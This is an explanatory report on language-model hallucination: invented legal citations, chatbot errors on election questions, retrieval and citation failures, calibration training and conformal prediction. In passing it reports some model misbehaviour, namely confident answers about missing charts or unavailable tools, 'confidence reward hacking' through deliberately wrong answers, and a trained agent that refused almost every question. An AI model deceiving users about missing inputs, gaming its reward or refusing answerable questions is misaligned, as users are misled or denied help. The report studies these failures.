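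The number of invented references kept rising through the summer of 2025, although models were improving. The total can rise while the error rate falls if use grows fast enough or people check less. The data stop before the release of the 2026 models, which Queen and Zou found rarely fabricated citations. The rate for 2026 may therefore be lower, but confirming this would require a new count.

### Who pays for the error

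Courts give people who file documents a strong reason to check them. In the best-known early example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two New York lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited".

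The legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. Bloomberg's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that the list had about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, around 90% of them from that year. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had 2,334 by November 2026.

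The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November. He credits better models and tools, but part of the fall may be due to delays in finding cases. The 2026 figures total 1,390, while the list grew by about 1,620 entries, so more than 200 of the new entries are apparently older cases that he found later. The counts for recent quarters may rise in the same way.

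The list contains only errors that a judge or an opponent noticed and a court then wrote about. It would never include an invented case in a letter to a tenant or a draft contract. Charlotin told Robert that, all things considered, there aren't many cases, which is fair only as a comment on the courts' total workload.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people who represent themselves. They often do so because they can't get a lawyer. They may lose their case over an invented precedent, so c is very high. But fear of a penalty is not enough to protect them, because they may not know that a model can invent a precedent, and they have less practice than lawyers in looking cases up.

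In other kinds of work, the people harmed by an error are not the ones who could have caught it. In 2025 Deloitte refunded part of its fee to the Australian government for a report that contained invented references. A client that hires consultants pays partly to avoid checking the facts itself, and in this case someone outside had to check them. The refund cost the firm money, which gives it a reason to check next time. Someone who gets a wrong answer directly from a chatbot rarely has anyone to ask for a refund.

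### Voting information

Voters can check a registration deadline for free on their state's election website, but only if they think to do so. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, two organisations tested how well chatbots answered election questions and got very different results.

States United's *AI and Elections* describes two rounds of testing ChatGPT and Google's AI search with common questions. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. Early in 2026, the researchers found no errors in 402 responses. At least 79 of these were only lists of links, which contained little that could be wrong, and the second round covered three states instead of six. Even so, if 1% of the written answers had contained errors, the researchers would probably have found at least one.

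A correct answer can still mislead by leaving something out. In the same round, ChatGPT omitted declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. Every name listed is real, and a voter who doesn't know the field can't tell that one is missing. ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in only 39.4% of its responses, so most answers didn't direct voters to where they could spot the omission.

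The form of an answer can also change without notice. Around 2 February 2026, partway through that round, Google began to replace its written summaries on election questions with lists of links. The summaries had mentioned the state's election website 55.6% of the time, but the lists never did. The lists had more sources (an average of 9.6, up from 3.7) but nothing to help a voter decide which to trust.

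The other test found many more errors. The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The election questions went beyond how to vote, and long answers had more chances to fail because one error was enough.

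On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the election, OpenAI announced a new source of voting information for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a link between ChatGPT and Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles deadlines and polling places with state and local officials. Both tests took place months earlier, so they can't show whether this link helps.

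The two tests used different questions, chatbots and definitions of an error, so they don't show whether accuracy rose or fell during the year. A voter could learn little from either published rate. Someone who had read only about the error-free round would have had good reason to stop checking answers, and could then have got a false one by asking a different chatbot a different kind of question.

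### Are experts and reference works any better?

People have always relied on sources they can't check. Doctors misdiagnose, encyclopedias contain mistakes, and few patients look up the studies behind a prescription. Being unable to verify an answer therefore doesn't by itself distinguish asking a chatbot from asking a doctor. But Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, compares chatbots with more familiar sources and concludes that the usual strategies for deciding what to believe don't carry over well. How far this is true depends on the strategy.

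People who cannot check an answer can look at the track record of its source. Models have an advantage here, because researchers can put thousands of questions to a model in a day and publish the results. AA-Omniscience, for example, has 6,000 questions, and nobody has tested a family doctor on them. But a model's record applies to only one version, which the company may replace within months, and it is an average over subjects. A good record on capital cities is no evidence that the model knows the birthdays of obscure people. A doctor's record is harder to measure, but it comes from one person doing much the same work for years.

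Accountability is a clearer reason to trust an expert over a chatbot. A lawyer who cites an invented case in a court filing can face a fine and public embarrassment, and a consulting firm can lose its fee and its client. The risk of these penalties gives professionals a reason to check their work and to turn down questions outside their field. A chatbot company also suffers if its product gets a bad reputation, but it usually faces no penalty for a particular wrong answer, and often nobody tells it that the answer was wrong.

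Readers also know some of the reasons people get things wrong. *New sources of inaccuracy* reports that current research attributes human misinformation to cognitive bias, motivated reasoning or attempts to deceive. A customer can therefore discount a salesman's claims about his own product. A wrong date from a chatbot gives no such clue, because the chatbot has nothing to gain from 1989 over 1987. This lack of motive is an advantage on contested subjects, as long as nobody has instructed the model to take a side. Costello and colleagues found that most of the models they tested would promote a conspiracy theory when told to, though GPT-5.2 almost always refused.

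A model's confidence is a poor guide to hallucination or instability. Moore (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models, like people, are overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, so their stated confidence is least reliable on hard questions, where readers most need it.

Reference works also have the advantage that everyone reads the same text. If an encyclopedia gives a wrong date, any reader can notice, and one correction fixes it for all of them. A chatbot writes a new answer for each person, and often only that person sees it. An expert could spot an error in that answer at once, but experts seldom ask the questions beginners ask.

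Language models can be better than other sources on well-documented subjects. Costello and colleagues note that earlier studies found few falsehoods when chatbots discussed prominent scientific issues. A person asking how vaccines work may get a clearer and more accurate explanation from a good model than from a hurried doctor or a random website, and can ask as many follow-up questions as they like.

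Whether a chatbot helps also depends on what the person would do otherwise. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may be choosing between a chatbot and no advice, so even a source that is sometimes wrong may leave them better off, provided they look up every case it cites before filing. A voter checking a deadline has less to gain, because the state election office provides it for free and is legally responsible for getting it right.

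## What retrieval and citations add, and where they fail

A reader who can't judge an answer may still be able to check its sources. Retrieval supplies the model with relevant documents, and citations link sentences in the answer to those documents. Retrieval prevents many errors, but a cited document can be real and still not support the sentence that cites it.

### From a question to a cited answer

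The answer to the question "What standard do American federal courts use to judge restrictions on abortion?" changed in 2022. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that a state may not place an "undue burden" on a woman seeking an abortion. It overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), and courts now apply rational basis review, which requires only a rational link between a law and a legitimate aim.

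A retrieval system turns the question into a search query, either keywords or a list of numbers that represents the question's meaning. It compares the query with an index of documents, usually cut into short passages, and ranks the passages by how relevant they seem. The software puts the top few passages into the prompt along with the question. The model writes its answer token by token, as it would without the passages, and adds markers that the software turns into links.

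Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name and a formula:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y is an answer, and the sum runs over the top-ranked passages z, typically five or ten. One network, the retriever, represents the question as a list of numbers q and each passage as a list of numbers d, and makes p(z | x) proportional to e^(d·q). A second network, the generator, computes the probability of the answer given each passage.

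Suppose the retriever finds one passage from *Casey* and one from *Dobbs*, and the score d·q is 0.85 higher for *Casey*. The probabilities of the passages are about 0.7 and 0.3. If the generator gives "undue burden" a probability of 0.9 with *Casey* and 0.1 with *Dobbs*, its total probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. If "rational basis" gets 0.05 and 0.85, its total is 0.29. The outdated answer is more probable even though the retriever found the right case, because the retriever scores how well a passage matches the question, not whether it is still good law.

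In a second version, Lewis and colleagues computed the sum separately for each token, so one answer could draw on several passages. When this system wrote about Ernest Hemingway, one passage had the most influence at the start of "The Sun Also Rises" and another at the start of "A Farewell to Arms". After the first token of each title, the passages had similar influence, because the generator could complete the titles from knowledge stored in its weights, which retrieval supplements but does not replace.

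Current search agents don't compute this sum. The software puts all the passages into one prompt without assigning each a numerical weight. The model also chooses what to search for and when to stop, whereas Lewis and colleagues searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia from December 2018. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, describe a fact-checking program that works like such an agent. A model writes a query, gets five candidate sources, and opens up to two web pages and one PDF. If it decides it needs more evidence, it searches again, for up to five rounds. A second search can make up for a bad first query, but a model that finds a clear passage from *Casey* may stop there.

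### One question, four failures

The search may not find *Dobbs* at all. The model should then report that it found nothing useful. The search tool Consensus did this in a test described by McGill University, when it was asked to summarise research on "venous vitreous adenoma", an invented disease. Systems that always answer do badly in this situation. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, Lewis and colleagues' system was right only 11.8% of the time on one set of questions.

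The search may also find a document that is wrong or out of date. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, report that Lexis+ AI, a commercial legal research tool, gave *Casey*'s since-overturned undue burden standard as current law. Such an answer can be faithful to its source and still false. Jokes cause the same problem. According to *New sources of inaccuracy*, Google's AI Overview in February 2025 presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers.

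Even when the prompt includes *Dobbs*, the model may answer "undue burden", because its training text contains three decades of writing about *Casey*, and associations learned from that writing compete with the supplied text. The model may also add something that no document contains, as Westlaw's research tool did when it described a nonexistent paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules.

Finally, a correct answer may have the wrong citation. If "rational basis review" links to *Casey*, a reader who opens the link will find the opposite and may reject the correct answer.

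### Citation precision and recall

*Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. Consider this short answer:

| Sentence | Citations | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal courts apply rational basis review to abortion restrictions. | *Dobbs*, and a later ruling that follows it | Yes, by both |
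| The Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022. | *Dobbs* | Yes |
| *Casey* had used an "undue burden" standard. | *Roe v. Wade* (1973) | No |
| State constitutions may still protect abortion. | None | No |

Three of the four citations support their sentences, so precision is 75%. Two of the four sentences have support, so recall is 50%. These figures are close to those in a 2023 study of early AI search engines. Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, reports that about 75% of the engines' citations supported their statements and that about half of the statements had no supporting citation.

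Neither measure shows whether an answer is true. All four sentences in the table are true, although two lack support. An answer consisting only of the sentence "Courts use the undue burden standard", with a link to *Casey*, would score 100% on both measures and be false. A system can also raise its recall by leaving out claims that are hard to source, even if the reader needs them.

### Legal research tools in 2024

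Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested three legal research tools whose makers had advertised retrieval as a cure for hallucination. LexisNexis, for example, promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Read narrowly, the promise covers only whether the linked cases exist, which software can check against a database, and not whether they support the answer.

The researchers wrote more than 200 questions, registered their plan in advance and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it wrongly claimed that a source supported it. They counted refusals and answers without proper citations as incomplete. Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of the questions and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on about 33%. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about 17%, but more than 60% of its answers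 were incomplete.

When incomplete answers are excluded, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinations, compared with 44% for Westlaw's tool and at least 42% for Ask Practical Law AI. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate across all answers, but a lawyer who got a complete answer was about twice as likely to get a hallucination from Ask Practical Law AI.

All three products did better than GPT-4, which had no legal database, so retrieval helped. The researchers chose questions that would expose weaknesses, so the error rates are probably higher than in everyday legal work, and the products have changed since 2024. The study still shows that a trustworthy database is not enough to make answers reliable.

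### Web search on hard questions

HalluHard is a newer and broader test. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. A model generated two follow-up user questions in each conversation, and every question came with an instruction to cite sources. For every subject except programming, the fact-checking program described above sampled up to five claims from each answer and opened the cited sources. A claim failed if the reference was wrong or the source didn't support it. For programming, the researchers counted an answer as a failure if it contained invented packages or functions. The table gives failure rates in percent, without and then with web search.

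| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 → 33.0 | 84.0 → 29.6 | 85.6 → 29.2 | 25.7 → 29.0 | 60.0 → 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5 → 35.6 | 75.3 → 52.6 | 74.0 → 48.8 | 32.2 → 15.8 | 53.8 → 38.2 |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. However, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with search on legal questions, as did Claude on programming.

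Search mainly fixed the references. On the research questions, it reduced the share of claims with a wrong reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude. But the cited source still failed to support 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Claude's. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when its questions must have answers that don't change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper exists would miss this error.

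Fan and colleagues suggest that models often couldn't open the PDFs they found. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers and Claude more encyclopedias, so part of Claude's advantage may come from choosing sources that are easier to read. The checker is also imperfect, agreeing with two human annotators on 87.9% of judgments about support in a sample of about 120 claims. The annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%.

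An earlier test shows that AI search tools can fail even at identifying a source. Techdirt's *Tow Center Study Again Shows “AI” Sucks At Conveying Accurate News* describes a Tow Center study of eight such tools, which Columbia Journalism Review published in March 2025. Researchers picked ten articles from each of a group of publishers and asked the tools for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. More than 60% of the answers were wrong, ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok. Tracing an article is an unusual request, and the tools are now old, so these rates don't show how accurate AI search answers are today.

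### How far search lowers error rates

Search helps most when a question has a short, published answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the thinking version of GPT-5 got 55% of SimpleQA questions right and 40% wrong without the web. Fan and colleagues put its accuracy with search at 95.1%, which leaves at most 4.9% wrong. About 3% of the test's reference answers may be mistaken, so there is little room for improvement.

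OpenAI also measured false claims in longer answers. The next table shows the percentage of claims that were false, first without search and then with it. The figures come from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Model | Concepts | Specific people, places and things | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1 → 0.7 | 1.4 → 0.8 | 3.7 → 1.0 |
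| o3 | 5.9 → 4.5 | 7.9 → 5.1 | 24.2 → 5.7 |

For both models, search removed about three-quarters of the errors in biographies but only a quarter to a third of the errors about concepts. The theory of rare facts would predict this difference, because details of a person's life appear in fewer documents than explanations of a well-known idea. But a better model can help more than search, since GPT-5 made fewer errors in biographies without search than the older o3 made with it.

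Error rates were higher on questions like those people actually ask. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were false, compared with 12.7% of o3's. At least one major error appeared in 4.8% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers and 22.0% of o3's.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a hallucination rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing, in five areas that include law, finance and current events. In HalluHard, Fan and colleagues report an average of 38.2% for the same model. Both figures can be right because the tests differed. OpenAI used typical ChatGPT prompts and looked for factual errors. Fan and colleagues asked hard questions, including research questions, half of which were about little-known papers, and they also counted true claims as failures when the cited source didn't support them.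 OpenAI's figure is therefore closer to how often a typical reader meets a false statement, while HalluHard's is closer to how often someone who opens the links on a specialised question will fail to find the support.

People don't always support their statements well either. ScholarQA-CS is a test of literature reviews in computer science, scored partly on how well citations support the statements. GPT-5 with web access scored 55% and human experts scored 54%, according to a *Nature* report quoted by HumanProgress.

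All these models date from 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than GPT-5.5 on user-flagged conversations, and GPT-6 Astra has since improved on Sol. These results don't show how much of the progress is due to search.

### Answers about material that never arrived

Retrieval and file uploads can fail without the user noticing. For instance, a scanned discharge letter may contain no machine-readable text, so the model receives the request for a summary but not the letter. It can still write a plausible summary because it has learned what such letters usually contain.

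OpenAI removed all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, to test whether its models would answer anyway. It reported in August 2025 that o3 confidently answered 86.7% of the questions and GPT-5 answered 9%. With a broken browsing tool, o3 misled the user 61% of the time and GPT-5 did so 11% of the time. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with missing inputs and disabled tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

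In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking answered 88.8% of questions about missing charts when the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single integer, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI says the model put following the format ahead of declining to answer. This is only part of the cause, because the rate also rose from 34.1% to 54% when the format was lenient. Over the same period, the rate of deceptive answers in ordinary ChatGPT use fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, so an overall improvement can hide a large increase in one kind of failure.

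OpenAI reports a related test of GPT-6 Astra in which the model needed to search but the search tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra to mention that the tool was unavailable. This is a large gain, but users can't tell from the ratio alone how often Astra fails.

Users also can't rely on the model's explanation to show that something was missing. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a study in which GPT-5.1 scored higher on questions about images when the image was missing and the model wasn't told than when the researchers told it to guess. The study also found that a model's written reasoning doesn't show whether it is describing a real image. A high score on an image test is therefore weak evidence that the model used the images.

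Retrieval sometimes returns a document that doesn't contain the requested figure. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tests this with 204 questions about measurements that don't appear in a long document. As of August 2026, Claude Fable 5 with tools never invented a measurement, GPT-5.5 invented one about 2% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 invented one nearly 20% of the time. This is a small test by an industry analyst, so it is better evidence that models differ than of their exact rates.

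Application developers can have their software check that a file contains readable text and stop with an error message if it doesn't. A user who has the document can ask the model for its first sentence and compare the answer with the original. But this second check doesn't work for a web page the user has never seen.

### What a citation is worth to the reader

Citations help a lawyer check an answer faster. She can open *Dobbs*, find the passage and confirm the standard within minutes. Someone without legal training can open *Casey* just as easily and find the words "undue burden", exactly as the answer claimed. But the opinion itself doesn't show that the court overruled it 30 years later, so this reader would miss an error that the lawyer would catch.

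A citation can also make a false answer more persuasive. eWeek, reporting on the Tow Center study, points out that people are more likely to believe an answer that links to a trusted publication. But many links in that study were invented or led to republished or plagiarised copies. A reader who relies on the publisher's name without opening the link may believe a claim the publisher never printed.

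It is less clear how often people open citations. Plagiarism Today's *Why You Can't Fact-Check AI* (2026) found that six popular chatbots mostly imitate academic papers, with citations in the text and a list of references. It argues from the design, without measuring behaviour, that this format discourages clicking and that companies benefit from keeping people on their own sites. Columbia Journalism Review similarly describes AI search as cutting off traffic to original sources, which suggests that many readers stop at the answer.

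Showing the supporting quotation beside each claim would help more than a bare link, because the reader could compare the two without leaving the page. Software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source, which removes invented quotations. It is harder for software to check whether the quotation supports the claim, or whether a later document contradicts it. Readers without the relevant training may do better with a regularly updated source, such as a current legal guide, than with the original court judgment.

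## Abstention, calibrated confidence and statistical guarantees

Even with good sources, a model will get some answers wrong. Software that can identify the answers most likely to be wrong can withhold them, so readers get fewer answers but can rely on them more. Methods for doing this differ in how they estimate the likelihood of error and in what they guarantee about the remaining answers.

### Selective answering

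In *selective answering*, a model writes an answer and a separate program gives it a confidence score. If the score is below a threshold, the reader sees "I don't know" instead. The score can come from token probabilities, from agreement between repeated answers (as in semantic entropy), or from a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. *Coverage* is the share of questions answered, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong.

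Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It has 90% confidence in 40 of its answers, and 36 of these are right. It has 70% confidence in another 30, of which 21 are right, and 30% confidence in the last 30, of which 9 are right.

| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong answers shown | Risk | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 34 | 34% | 0 |
| 70% | 70% | 13 | 18.6% | 9 |
| 90% | 40% | 4 | 10% | 30 |

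Raising the confidence threshold from 70% to 90% removes 9 wrong answers and 21 right ones. That is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer is more than 2.3 times the benefit of a right one.

Comparing two systems is harder when they answer different shares of the questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives fewer wrong answers (0.05% of all questions against 8%) but also fewer right ones. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to answer, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. A fair test compares their error rates when both answer the same share of questions.

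### Calibrated but useless

The model in the table is calibrated because 90% of its 90%-confidence answers are right, and its accuracy also matches its confidence at 70% and 30%. Suppose it instead gave all 100 answers a confidence of 66%. It would still be calibrated, since 66 of them are right, but with any confidence threshold, users would see either every answer or none. Its AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, would fall from 0.79 to 0.5.

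The usual measure of calibration, *expected calibration error*, does not detect this difference. It groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. It is zero for both versions of the model. The *Brier score* is the average of (q − y)², where q is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. It does separate the two versions, giving 0.162 for the first and 0.224 for the second.

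Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, asked AI agents to rate their confidence after each task. On GAIA, a set of tasks that involve web browsing and handling files, newer models were better calibrated than older ones. But their confidence ratings were no better at separating successes from failures, and the ratings of some of the most recent models were worse. A user can estimate from such ratings roughly how often an agent fails, but can't tell from them which results to check.

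### Rewarding accurate confidence

Much of the later training of language models is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more probable. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, it favours guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q with each answer and subtracted the Brier penalty from the reward:

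reward = y − (q − y)²

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. A model that states 100% confidence earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, while one that states 60% earns 0.36. In general, the model earns the most by stating the true probability p, which gives an average reward of p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

If the calibration penalty is too large relative to the reward for correctness, a model can score better by giving a wrong answer on purpose. When the penalty counts double, a model with a 40% chance of being right averages −0.08 if it gives its best answer and states 40% confidence, but earns zero if it gives a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this "confidence reward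 hacking" and finds that it can occur on real datasets.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error |
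|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On questions like those it was trained on, the model became almost perfectly calibrated and lost less than a point of accuracy. On other datasets, its stated confidence was off by an average of 21 percentage points, which is half the base model's error but still far too much for someone deciding whether to act on a stated 90%. The model also still assigned high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

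Telling a model to reflect on its uncertainty is no substitute for this training. When Damani and colleagues gave this instruction to the model trained only to give right answers, its calibration error fell slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Training a model to decline

Developers can also train a model to decline by rewarding it more for declining than for answering wrongly. TruthRL, for example, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. It is hard to get the model to decline the right number of questions.

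Training of this kind typically compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Early on, the responses to a hard question may all be either wrong or refusals, so refusals always earn the higher reward. *KARL* (2026) calls this the "abstention trap". In an extreme case from *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a search agent trained from scratch learned to refuse 99.9% of the time when the reward for refusing was only 0.05. Milder versions also leave many questions unanswered. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that after training against hallucination, Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of facts that includes many obscure subjects.

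Researchers disagree about whether developers can control how often a model declines to answer by changing the reward for declining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that they can. But *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention* found that varying this reward from −0.5 to 0.5 changed TruthRL's coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings.

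In the same paper, 84.6% of the answers withheld using semantic entropy would have been wrong, against 84.3% for TruthRL, so TruthRL was no better at choosing which answers to withhold. Its risk was lower because training had also made its answers more accurate. Training a model only for accuracy and then applying a threshold with a probe gave an average risk 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage, and a developer can move that threshold at any time. Even so, about 26% of the answers shown were wrong. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the comparison between methods is more useful than the error rate.

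In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to follow a target in the prompt, such as "at least 90% of answers right". They used the same penalties for wrong answers as open rubrics do: 1 for a target of 50% and 9 for a target of 90%. They traced the failure of an earlier attempt with these penalties to the standard algorithm, which subtracts the average reward of a group of responses and then divides by the group's standard deviation. If half the responses are wrong and half are refusals, the wrong answers get −1 and the refusals get +1 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The model therefore got almost no signal about the target.

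After they removed the division and limited the largest penalties, the model began to respond to the accuracy target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

Obscure facts remained the exception. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the model's accuracy was on average 38 percentage points below the target, compared with 39 after ordinary training. He and colleagues note that errors on such questions usually come from missing knowledge. But a model that lacks a fact can still decline to answer, so the shortfall means that it often failed to detect that the fact was missing. Its training questions were about mathematics and combining facts, which may have given it little practice at detecting missing knowledge.

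### Doubt in words

Most people see phrases such as "I think" or "probably" rather than a confidence score, and a model can use these phrases however likely it is to be right. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites earlier evidence that these hedges often don't match the model's internal confidence.

Readers also interpret the same hedge differently, as *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) points out. If one reader takes "probably" to mean 60% and another 85%, no single use of the word is calibrated for both. That paper suggests treating each hedge as a range of probabilities, and found that further training made a model's hedges more reliable. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) builds a dictionary that gives each hedge a spread of perceived confidence. But three language models supplied the ratings,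 so the dictionary may not reflect how patients or voters read the words.

Numbers are clearer, but they can be less precise than they look. He and colleagues found that a model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward stated its confidence only in multiples of 0.1, although its instructions didn't limit decimal places. A confidence threshold of 0.95 then has the same effect as a threshold of 1.

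Words such as "probably" can mark one doubtful claim within a longer answer. A reader who sees "She was born in Leeds, probably in 1931" knows to check the year, but couldn't tell that from a single score for the whole answer.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that sets the threshold from a chosen error rate, using questions with known answers. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied it to answers that contain several claims:

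1. Choose an error target α, such as 10%, and collect n calibration questions, such as 100.
2. Have the model answer them, split each answer into claims, give every claim a confidence score, and have people mark it true or false.
3. For each answer, record the highest score of any false claim. If there are no false claims, record the lowest possible score.
4. Sort the n recorded scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, so the cut-off is the 91st score.
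5. In every new answer, keep only the claims that score above the cut-off.

Suppose a biography contains true claims with scores of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6, and false ones with scores of 0.7 and 0.3. Its recorded score is 0.7, the lowest cut-off that removes both false claims. That cut-off also removes the true claim that scored 0.6.

The 91st position comes from a symmetry argument. If the new question is like the calibration questions, its own recorded score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the 91st calibration score is therefore 91/101, or 90.1%. Using the 90th score would give 89.1%, just short of the target. In general,

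1 − α ≤ P(every remaining claim is true) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

provided, for the upper limit, that no two recorded scores are tied.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4, which is now obsolete. Fewer than a third of its biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised the share to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. The claims that remain are often those a reader could most easily have found elsewhere. For example, the filtered biography of Michael Valpy, a Canadian journalist, still described his work for *The Globe and Mail* but no longer gave his date of birth or his award nominations.

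The guarantee holds however bad the confidence scores are. With random scores, the cut-off rises until it removes almost everything, and an empty answer counts as correct. A company could therefore truthfully advertise a 90% guarantee for a system that hardly ever gives information, unless it also had to publish how much it removes.

### What the 90% refers to

The 90% probability is an average over possible calibration sets and new questions, so the chance that a particular answer is right may be higher or lower. The long-run success rate also depends on which calibration set a developer happens to collect. With 100 independent calibration questions, it varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so an unlucky developer might get 86%.

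A guarantee that holds on average over all questions can still fail for some users. Suppose four-fifths of the questions concern well-known subjects, where 95% of filtered answers are free of errors, and the rest concern obscure ones, where only 70% are. The average is 90%, but someone who asks only about obscure subjects gets a false claim in 30% of answers. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Cherian and colleagues that extends the guarantee to chosen groups of questions. The developer still has to choose groups that matter and find enough calibration questions for each.

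Another version of the method withholds whole answers. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) sampled several answers to each question and had the model decline if too few agreed. With 100 calibration questions and a 10% target, their rule picks the lowest threshold that lets through no more than nine wrong answers. But the 10% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. A system that answered only 20 of the 100 and got nine of those wrong would meet the target, although 45% of its answers would be wrong.

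Stable errors are especially damaging to this method. Suppose that on 12 of the 100 calibration questions, the model gives the same false answer every time it is asked. These answers have the highest possible agreement score, so any threshold that removes them also removes the correct answers, and the only way to meet the target is to decline every question. The guarantee still holds, but it doesn't make agreement a more reliable sign of truth.

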